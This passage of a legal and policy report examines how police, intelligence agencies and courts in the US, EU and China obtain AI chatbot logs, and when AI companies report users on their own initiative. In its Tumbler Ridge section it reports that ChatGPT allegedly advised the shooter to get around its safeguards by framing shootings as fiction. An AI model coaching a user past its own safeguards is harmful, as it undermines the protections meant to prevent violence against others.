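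| Preservation request | Nobody | Nothing | A copy that the company keeps while officials seek a subpoena, order or warrant |
| Emergency disclosure | The company | That someone may die or be seriously hurt | Whatever the company agrees to release |
| National Security Letter | A senior FBI official | A written statement that the records are relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation | Basic details identifying the user |
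| Individual foreign intelligence order | A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Conversations and account records |
| Section 702 directive | The same court approves yearly rules, but not each target | A reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad | Conversations and account records |

The rules for criminal cases come mainly from the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 for companies that carry or store other people's messages and files. An agent who suspected the roofer could start by telling the company to preserve his account, without a judge's approval or any evidence. The post *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* criticizes this power. The company would keep a copy for 90 days, or 180 if she renewed the request, even if the roofer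 deleted his chats the next morning. She could then subpoena his name and payment details, and ask a judge for a warrant once she had enough evidence.

The Act requires a warrant for the contents of conversations stored for 180 days or less, as PolicyRisk's *Stored Communications Act* explains, but lets officials obtain older contents with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer. It dates from 1986, when few people left messages on a company's computer for months. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, protects the contents of email regardless of age. Technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for all content since then.

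AI companies have adopted this custom, but some state it more clearly than others. In its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to give law enforcement user content only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", without saying which one it needs for content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks Anthropic's policy could also be more precise. Companies can rewrite these policies whenever they want, much as the British statistics board could drop its practice of refusing the police.

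OpenAI also promises to tell users about a demand before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. Users cannot challenge a demand they don't know about. Courts often order companies to keep demands secret, and the FBI can forbid a company to reveal a National Security Letter, though the company can ask a judge to review the ban.

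In an emergency, the company, rather than a judge, decides whether to disclose data. Officials must explain to OpenAI why they have no time to get legal process and how the data would avert the danger, but OpenAI may still refuse.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The Act covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. If an AI company is neither, then neither the Act's warrant rule nor its ban on voluntarily disclosing customers' messages to outsiders applies to it. That ban is the closest American law comes to a section 9 for conversation logs, though it permits disclosure in many more circumstances.

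Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal scholar, argues that the Act does apply. In her post *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, she notes that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as "contents". She sees no reason to treat prompts differently, and thinks the chatbot's answers are contents too. She also cites Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law experts, who found support in the Act's legislative history for the view that a communication does not need a second person.

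The government seems to agree. When federal agents sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in 2025, their affidavit cited the Act's provisions on stored communications, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual email template. OpenAI also cited the Act when it asked a federal judge to seal the ChatGPT logs of the person who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*. The judge refused, but that ruling concerned the secrecy of court records and did not decide what police need to obtain the logs.

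Lawyers on a 2026 conference panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, but they warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. The Act's protection for content held by a remote computing service looks especially hard for AI companies to rely on. It applies only if the company keeps the content solely to provide storage or processing and has no permission to read it to provide any other service. A company that trains its next model on customers' chats might fail that test. To keep those chats protected, it would then have to show that it is also a communication service, an issue its users are unlikely to know about.

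### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

If the Act did not apply, users would have to rely on the Constitution. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that people give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a customer's bank records in 1976. Applied strictly, the doctrine would let police read stored chats without a warrant.

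The Court limited the doctrine in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States*. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a man's phone had connected to. The Court held that he could still expect privacy in those records because they revealed so much about his life and hardly anyone can do without a phone. But it called the decision narrow, and lower courts disagreed about what else it covered. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* reported that federal courts did not yet appear to have decided whether chatbot histories were protected.

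The Court went further on June 29, 2026, in a case about the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police knew little about the robber except that he had seemed to be talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were near a place at a particular time. Google supplied anonymous data for phones within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery, then more data on a shorter list, and finally the identities of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery.

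In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only a couple of hours and Google held it. The vote was 6 to 3, with Justice Elena Kagan writing for five of the six, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The Court compared the data to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. It also found that users had not shared the data in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it.

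Lawyers disagree about how far the *Chatrie* ruling limits the third-party doctrine. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, conclude that the doctrine no longer applies to sensitive data if people did not share it for the company's own use. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* says the Court left open whether the doctrine applies to digital information. The legal directory Best Lawyers notes that the opinion never mentions artificial intelligence.

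Chat logs are at least as revealing as a phone's movements. It is harder to say whether users want the company to "see or use" what they type. The roofer wanted the company's system to read his bank statement so that it could add up the deposits. A prosecutor could compare him to a customer who hands his bank a check. The roofer's lawyer could reply that email providers' computers also read messages to filter out spam, without anyone losing their privacy. After *Chatrie* the roofer probably has the better argument. It would be weaker if he had let the company train on his chats, or if the chatbot had used plug-ins that sent them to several outside services.

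The Court distinguished the location data from bank records. If a user shares a bank statement with a chatbot, an investigator may therefore be able to get the statement from the bank without a warrant but need a warrant to get the same page from the chatbot company.

Users also need constitutional protection because the Stored Communications Act does not require courts to exclude evidence that officials obtained by violating it. Courts can exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search, but they do not always do so. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. More than seven years after the robbery, the Supreme Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

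Even if users won on all these points, they would still have much less protection than census respondents. A warrant requirement would let investigators read a conversation once they showed good reason, while Section 9 of Title 13 bars them from reading census responses no matter how good their reason is.

### Finding a person from a prompt

Police can use an ordinary warrant to seek a named suspect's records, or a reverse prompt request to ask an AI company who typed particular words.

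The first one known to the public came from a child abuse investigation. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting online with the administrator of several hidden websites that shared abuse material, but knew only his username. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and passed on some of his harmless exchanges with it, including one in which he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

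In September 2025, federal prosecutors obtained a warrant that described a ChatGPT user by a prompt, its approximate date of April 18, 2025, and ChatGPT's replies. It ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, session histories and internet addresses for that month. Forbes reported that it also asked for the user's other conversations. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, reports that OpenAI apparently sent a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and that the government arrested a suspect.

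Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was acceptable. The agents already had strong evidence against one person, and hardly anyone else could have typed the same odd question and received the same long replies. She is concerned about less distinctive prompts.

Suppose someone poisons a man with a common heart drug, and detectives ask an AI company for the account of every user who asked about a lethal dose in the month before he died. The company might find 3,000 such accounts. Most would belong to nurses, students, writers and people worried about a relative's pills, and the poisoner might not be among them. The detectives would need evidence against a named suspect before they opened his log, but this request would give them names and possibly conversations for 3,000 people with no evidence against any particular one.

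The Treasury's 1943 request for the Washington list was similar, because it also started from a trait instead of a suspect.

An AI company could also search conversations by meaning instead of exact words. Software such as Anthropic's Clio already sorts conversations by subject, so the police could ask for a list of everyone who seemed to be planning a blockade or looking for an abortion in another state. The list would depend on the software's inferences about what people meant.

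OpenAI's policy requires officials to unambiguously identify the account they want, which gives the company grounds to refuse a request based on a prompt that matches 3,000 accounts. But the Homeland Security warrant suggests that OpenAI can search for a prompt across accounts, and a judge could order it to do so again. *Chatrie* didn't settle how specific a reverse warrant must be. Lower courts could require probable cause to suspect everyone the search identifies, which would rule out nearly all such warrants. They could instead accept probable cause that each person has useful evidence, even as a witness. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested something like this second standard at oral argument.

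A new method of obtaining data can spread quickly. After Google began answering geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all warrants it received in the United States. Google put an end to these warrants by storing location histories on users' phones, where it could no longer search them. An AI company could get a similar result with sealed processing, which prevents it from reading the conversations it handles.

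### Foreign intelligence

In intelligence investigations, the government can ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order against a particular person. The court hears only the government's side and must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy. Such an order can cover someone inside the United States, including an American.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States and direct American companies to hand over their communications, without a separate court order for each target. A court approves the general rules once a year. The agencies also collect what Americans write to those targets, and Congress has argued for years about whether officials should need a warrant to search that material for an American's name.

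Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection under it continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved a year of surveillance in March, and Congress had provided that existing orders would run until their own expiry dates. The current approval expires on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In November, the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. As of November 18, it was still unsettled whether the annual defense bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

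Unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target starting in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that in June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Companies must still comply with existing directives and can challenge them only before the surveillance court.

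No court has publicly ruled on whether AI companies fall under Section 702. The law applies to electronic communication service providers, a term that includes both categories in the Stored Communications Act, electronic communication services and remote computing services (storage and processing). It also covers other companies with access to communications, or to the equipment that carries or stores them, with some exclusions, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1881*. The storage and processing category includes Facebook and Google, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and it describes what a chatbot company does fairly well.

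In 2022 the surveillance court examined one unnamed provider's services separately and ruled that it did not fit the definition (ZwillGen, 2023). According to sources cited in NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill*, the service was a data center, which did not itself let customers send or receive messages. Congress added the wording about equipment in 2024. An AI company would now have trouble arguing that it is outside the law because, even if a court decides that a chatbot is not a messaging service, the company's servers store the conversations.

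When users' lawyers argue that an AI company is a communication or computing service, they help protect the roofer from the police, because the warrant rule then applies. But the same argument makes the company a provider under Section 702, so a journalist in Nairobi who uses the same chatbot is exposed to surveillance.

Collecting chatbot conversations may expose Americans less than collecting email, because a chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant. An intelligence agency that collects a foreign target's email gets both sides of his correspondence with Americans. But a target may paste an American colleague's letters into a chatbot, and AI agents may expose more. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a technologist's warning that agents connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private communications,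 screenshots and login credentials. If the AI company stores that material, one person's log could contain many other people's messages.

### What the companies' figures show

The two companies with the clearest published figures report the following requests from governments.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146 led to disclosure) | 75 (62 led to disclosure) | 10 (1 led to disclosure) |
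| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7 led to disclosure) | 2 (both led to disclosure) | 0 |

The latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page show that content requests have risen about eighteenfold in two years, from 8 in the first half of 2024. They are still rare relative to ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users in late 2025, at about one request in six months for every five million users.

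OpenAI released data in response to 83 percent of content requests in the second half of 2025, but only one of ten emergency requests. It did not publish its reasons, but it may have refused weak emergency requests or often had nothing useful to give.

These numbers count requests, and one request can cover several people. Anthropic's two content requests covered eight accounts, and an account may hold years of conversations. OpenAI's table for late 2025 does not list preservation requests, while Anthropic reported seven, covering 29 accounts. Neither company says which agencies made the requests or what crimes they were investigating, so readers cannot tell how many came from immigration officers. The tables also leave out reports companies make to the police on their own initiative.

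The US government requires companies to report national security demands only in wide bands. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic publishes its band a year late, and its latest, for 2024, is 0 to 99 demands targeting 0 to 99 accounts. Either company may have received none in these periods, and OpenAI may have received three times as many national security demands as warrants for content.

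The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts from xAI, but the warrant is under seal, so the legal authority it cited is not public. The warrant to OpenAI was also under seal until shortly before Forbes reported it in October 2025.

### Access without a demand to the company

Investigators often find chat logs on a suspect's own devices, and AI companies' counts of government data requests never include those cases. In one vandalism case, the suspect gave officers his passcode and permission to search his phone. They found he had asked ChatGPT what happens to people who smash windshields.

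In *United States v. Heppner*, officials obtained AI conversation logs by searching a home. Bradley Heppner, a former executive, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on possible defenses after receiving a grand jury subpoena. When officials arrested him for fraud, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, according to Rome's *AI and Privilege*. Heppner argued that the documents were privileged because he had prepared them for talks with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected this argument in a written ruling on February 17, 2026, partly because users accept a privacy policy that lets Anthropic collect what they type.

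That ruling came before *Chatrie* and concerned attorney-client privilege, which protects only confidential communications with a lawyer. A person can lose that privilege and still have the right to demand a warrant. Prosecutors had a warrant in Heppner's case. Their approach resembles the FTC's when it sought companies' own copies of their census forms. Congress protected those copies in 1962, but no law protects a printout of a conversation with Claude in the same way.

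In *United States v. Kim* in June 2026, another Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. The judge did not rule on the defendant's argument that the search would collect privileged material, and left him free to claim privilege for particular items later.

Private parties can also obtain logs through the courts. The Stored Communications Act limits what they can subpoena from a service provider, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains, but they can ask an opponent to hand over the opponent's own chats. The largest known disclosure came from a copyright infringement suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

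In May 2025, in a lawsuit that publishers had brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. In November she ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names does not always make a log anonymous, but a protective order restricts what the lawyers may do with the conversations. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had no practical way to object.

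These orders did not give the police anything, but the preservation order kept conversations that people believed they had deleted, and a criminal investigator with a warrant might have been able to obtain them.

### The European Union and China

Until recently, a French prosecutor who wanted data from a company in Ireland usually had to ask the Irish authorities for help, which could take months. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation of 2023, which applies from August 18, 2026, lets officials in one member state send an order directly to a service provider's representative in another. The company has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

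For any crime, a prosecutor can order the release of data that identifies a user. For content, a judge must approve the order, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, although some offenses, such as certain computer crimes, qualify regardless of the sentence. Officials must usually also notify the authorities in the country where the provider has its representative, but not if the crime took place in the officials' own country and the suspect lives there. The notified authorities can refuse the order on limited grounds, including a clear breach of fundamental rights.

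The regulation's definitions also leave it unclear whether it covers chatbots. It covers communication services, and other online services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of what they offer. A chatbot that stores a user's conversations for years fits the second category better than one that deletes them when the window closes. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, and in its January 2026 policy it still tells officials outside Ireland to go through diplomatic or similar channels. If the regulation covers ChatGPT, French and German prosecutors no longer have to use those channels.

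Even with faster orders, a European investigator must name a crime, and a judge must approve access to content. Chinese law gives the state much broader powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when those agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but approval comes from within the security apparatus, not from an independent court.

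China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid providers to unlawfully retain user input that could reveal who the user is. The rules restrain companies but do not protect users from the state agencies that the other laws empower. How often those agencies demand chat logs is unknown, because Chinese AI companies do not publish figures comparable to OpenAI's. The agencies' powers can also affect people outside China. The privacy policy of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular abroad in early 2025, said that it stored users' data on servers in China, so a roofer in Ohio who gave the chatbot his bank statement for help with a tax question would have put the statement within reach of Chinese law.

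## When do AI companies report conversations to the police on their own initiative?

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, without a government request, to a clearinghouse that passes evidence of child abuse to the police. Governments asked it for the content of conversations 146 times in the same period. AI companies also report threats of violence to the police, though no US federal law requires them to.

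Census staff check forms for missing or contradictory answers, but they don't search them for people who might be dangerous. If a clerk came across something alarming, section 9 of Title 13 would not let her tell the police. AI companies have a reason to look that the Census Bureau lacks. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a crime, the victims may blame the company for the chatbot's answers.

### Child abuse material

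Section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to do so faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first violation. The law does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material, so a company that does not look for it would have little to report.

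The Fourth Amendment is a reason to keep company searches voluntary. It restricts searches by the government, and courts have generally let prosecutors use what companies find when they choose to search. If the law required companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the state and needed a warrant.

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily look for child sexual exploitation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known images. Another 2,018 came from software that recognizes uncataloged images. Only 193 concerned other conduct, such as grooming or trafficking.

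Most of these reports therefore depend on a file that is illegal to possess, so reviewers hardly need to interpret what the user meant. The totals are not a count of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image and also counts supplementary reports. Each report may include the material itself and information about the user and the child.

### How a threat reaches the police

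Threats are harder to judge, because the evidence is usually only what somebody typed. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), software flags conversations that may break the company's rules. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look at the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, close the account or send the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal a ban, but the company describes no way to contest a report to the police.

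The process depends on people reading conversations that users may think are private. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over a related practice, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Both companies have changed what they tell users about when they might go to the police.

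| Company and date | When it may tell the police |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not discussed a target, a method or a time |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Disclosure is necessary to protect someone's health and safety, among other grounds |
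| Anthropic, July 2026 | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, address illegal activity, or protect Anthropic and others |

OpenAI's first statement, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), also said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The April rule likewise covers only harm to others. For users at risk of harming themselves, OpenAI relies on crisis lines, alerts to the parents of teenagers and a planned feature that would notify a contact the user has chosen.

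Anthropic's privacy policy already allowed reports to the police before the July revision, as ConductAtlas's comparison of the two versions shows, though some critics thought the revision introduced them. Anthropic describes the change in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* as clarifying when it may share data, but the new list of grounds is still very broad. Its standard for volunteering a conversation is looser than its standard for police requests made without a warrant or subpoena, which it grants only if someone may be in imminent physical danger.

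Undeclared income is an "illegal activity", so the policy's wording would allow Anthropic to send the roofer's conversation to the tax office. Nothing suggests that it has ever done this. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it would also restrict such reports, because it lets a provider volunteer a conversation to the government only in listed circumstances, such as an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, or when the provider accidentally comes across evidence of a crime. A company might argue that its users had consented to wider disclosure by accepting the privacy policy.

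### Two reports by Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who makes these decisions, how quickly, or against what threshold, though he does not object to the report itself. The gap between the message and the call supports his criticism, since it would be a long delay if the company had thought the danger imminent.

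In the second case, a woman in Florida told Claude on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a human team reported them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home and that she told them she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings.

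That law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. A private paper diary would probably not qualify, but a message to a chatbot may, partly because company staff read flagged conversations. The monitoring that uncovered her words could therefore also help make them a crime.

Anthropic made at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the reports were about threats made in Claude conversations, and the company gave the police identifying information about the users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. The Focal is a small local site, and its figures cover only cases in which Anthropic was the possible victim, so they provide little evidence of how the company handles threats against other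 people.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself. Within two weeks, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 and had not told the police.

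OpenAI's software had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. Staff had raised alarms about her at the time, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral.

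Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after her name became public. The ban had shown her that the company was monitoring her, but it gave the police no information.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before the letter, and that it would have referred the June account under the new ones. She did not mention applying the new criteria to accounts OpenAI had already banned. In March, Solomon asked the company to do that by reassessing every message it had flagged in the past year and deciding whether the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) should see it, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

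His request resembled a reverse prompt request because it started from a kind of message rather than a suspect. No judge was involved, and OpenAI would have done the selecting. O'Leary had already promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger a flag.

In the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Settlement talks failed. In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month the province sued the company in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history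 with the government (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The lawsuits concern what ChatGPT told her as well as OpenAI's silence. Mother Jones magazine reported in September that the chatbot had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

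Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), summarizing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI asked the court on December 7 to dismiss the cases, arguing that it did not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the user over 1,800 times and suggested that she see a professional more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI rebut the claim that its product encouraged her, but they also support the families' claim that it had a duty to warn, because a user refused that often is easy to notice.

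### The fight over her chat logs

OpenAI asked to keep the logs in the court file secret, citing the RCMP investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and set the logs' release for December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she reasoned that much of the material had already appeared in the press, that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it.

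Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, though another court could decide differently after fuller briefing. If courts held that the Act does not cover chatbots, the duty to report child abuse material might lapse along with the limits on voluntarily disclosing conversations, because Congress imposed that duty on the same two kinds of provider that the Act covers. Both companies would probably continue reporting even if the law no longer required it.

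### Is there a duty to report threats?

American courts do not usually require people to warn others about a third person's crimes. The exception OpenAI mentioned comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The families can argue that a company knows much of what that therapist knew if it has read a user's violent messages and judged them serious enough for a ban. OpenAI can reply that its reviewers, unlike a therapist, have not examined the user and see only text from a stranger who may be writing a story.

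OpenAI faces a similar suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people, and Florida has opened a criminal investigation. The post *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026) mentions both. The LessWrong forum rejected the post as machine-written, so its count of more than twenty cases over users who moved toward violence or suicide is doubtful.

In September, B.C. Attorney General Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The request falls short of a bill with a defined reporting threshold.

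Since February 2024, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. As with American law on child abuse material, companies must report only what they become aware of, and the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users. It's unclear how far the duty applies to ordinary chats. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.

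The argument for a legal duty to report is that voluntary rules leave the decision to a company with other interests to protect, such as its reputation for privacy. OpenAI set its own threshold in 2025, and no outsider could object because none knew about the account. A legal duty would at least let the public debate the threshold. It might not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, since even if officers had visited in June 2025, they might have found no grounds to act.

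### False alarms

Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police. Civil liberties advocates object that software will flag novelists, people joking and people describing violent thoughts they would never act on. Some will then meet armed officers, which is dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. Others will read about such cases and stop confiding in a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

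The share of reports to the police that are false depends on how rare real attackers are. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were planning an attack, that would be 800 people. Software that flagged 90 percent of them and one in every thousand other users would send reviewers 720 real cases and about 800,000 false ones. If reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the false cases and kept 90 percent of the real ones, the police would get about 8,650 reports, of which about 650 would be real.

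In this example, roughly one report in 13 would concern a real plan, even though both the software and the reviewers are very accurate. The system would still miss about 150 attackers. If attackers were ten times rarer, fewer than one report in a hundred would be real. The numbers are invented, but reasonable changes to them still leave most reports false, and a looser threshold makes an even larger share false. Whether one real warning justifies 12 mistaken visits depends largely on what the officers do when they arrive.

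A duty to report would probably lead companies to make more false reports. If the law punished them only for failing to report, they would have a strong reason to pass doubtful cases to the police, who would have to sort through them.

Figures on accuracy are scarce. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and upheld 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, or about one in nine. Those bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude is not available, so readers can learn almost nothing about threats from them. O'Leary promised in February to work with Canada on transparency about OpenAI's reports to law enforcement. Ten months later, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's transparency page gives the total number of users the company has reported to the police over threats of violence.

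## What has protected sensitive records held by private bodies?

A government can write secrecy into the law governing its own statistics office. AI companies are private, and their files are more like those of a university or a clinic. Private bodies have also promised people secrecy, and investigators have tested those promises.

### The Belfast tapes

In 2001 Boston College began recording the memories of people who had taken part in the Troubles, the armed conflict in Northern Ireland, for the Belfast Project. The journalist Ed Moloney proposed and directed the project. Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) who had served time in a British prison, interviewed 26 people from the republican side. The project also recorded 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups.

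Some interviewees were describing unsolved killings, so the wording of the confidentiality promise mattered. According to the First Circuit's *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (2012), the college's librarian, Robert O'Neill, warned Moloney at the outset that he could not guarantee the college could refuse a court order. Moloney's contract accordingly required him to promise interviewees confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows". The agreement the interviewees signed omitted those words. It restricted access to the tapes until after the speaker's death and added that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me".

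The college used codes in place of names, and only Moloney and the librarian were to have the key. The project's leaders had planned to keep copies in Belfast but decided that only the United States was safe. Storing the records there gave little protection, because a treaty obliges the United States and Britain to gather evidence for each other's criminal investigations.

In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two men who had since died. News reports in Northern Ireland revealed that Dolours Price, a former IRA member, had talked to academics in Boston and had admitted involvement in the murder of Jean McConville, whom the IRA had abducted in 1972 as a suspected informer. The following year the British government asked the United States for help on behalf of the police in Northern Ireland. A commissioner appointed by a US court subpoenaed the interviews with Price and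 with the late IRA commander Brendan Hughes. A second set of subpoenas demanded every interview with information about McConville's abduction and death.

The college handed over the Hughes tapes, since its promise to him had ended with his death, and asked the court to block the rest. Judge William Young refused. He read the interviews privately, ordered the release of Price's, and then ordered the release of 85 more under the second set of subpoenas. The college did not appeal the order to release Price's interviews, so Moloney and McIntyre continued to challenge it without the college.

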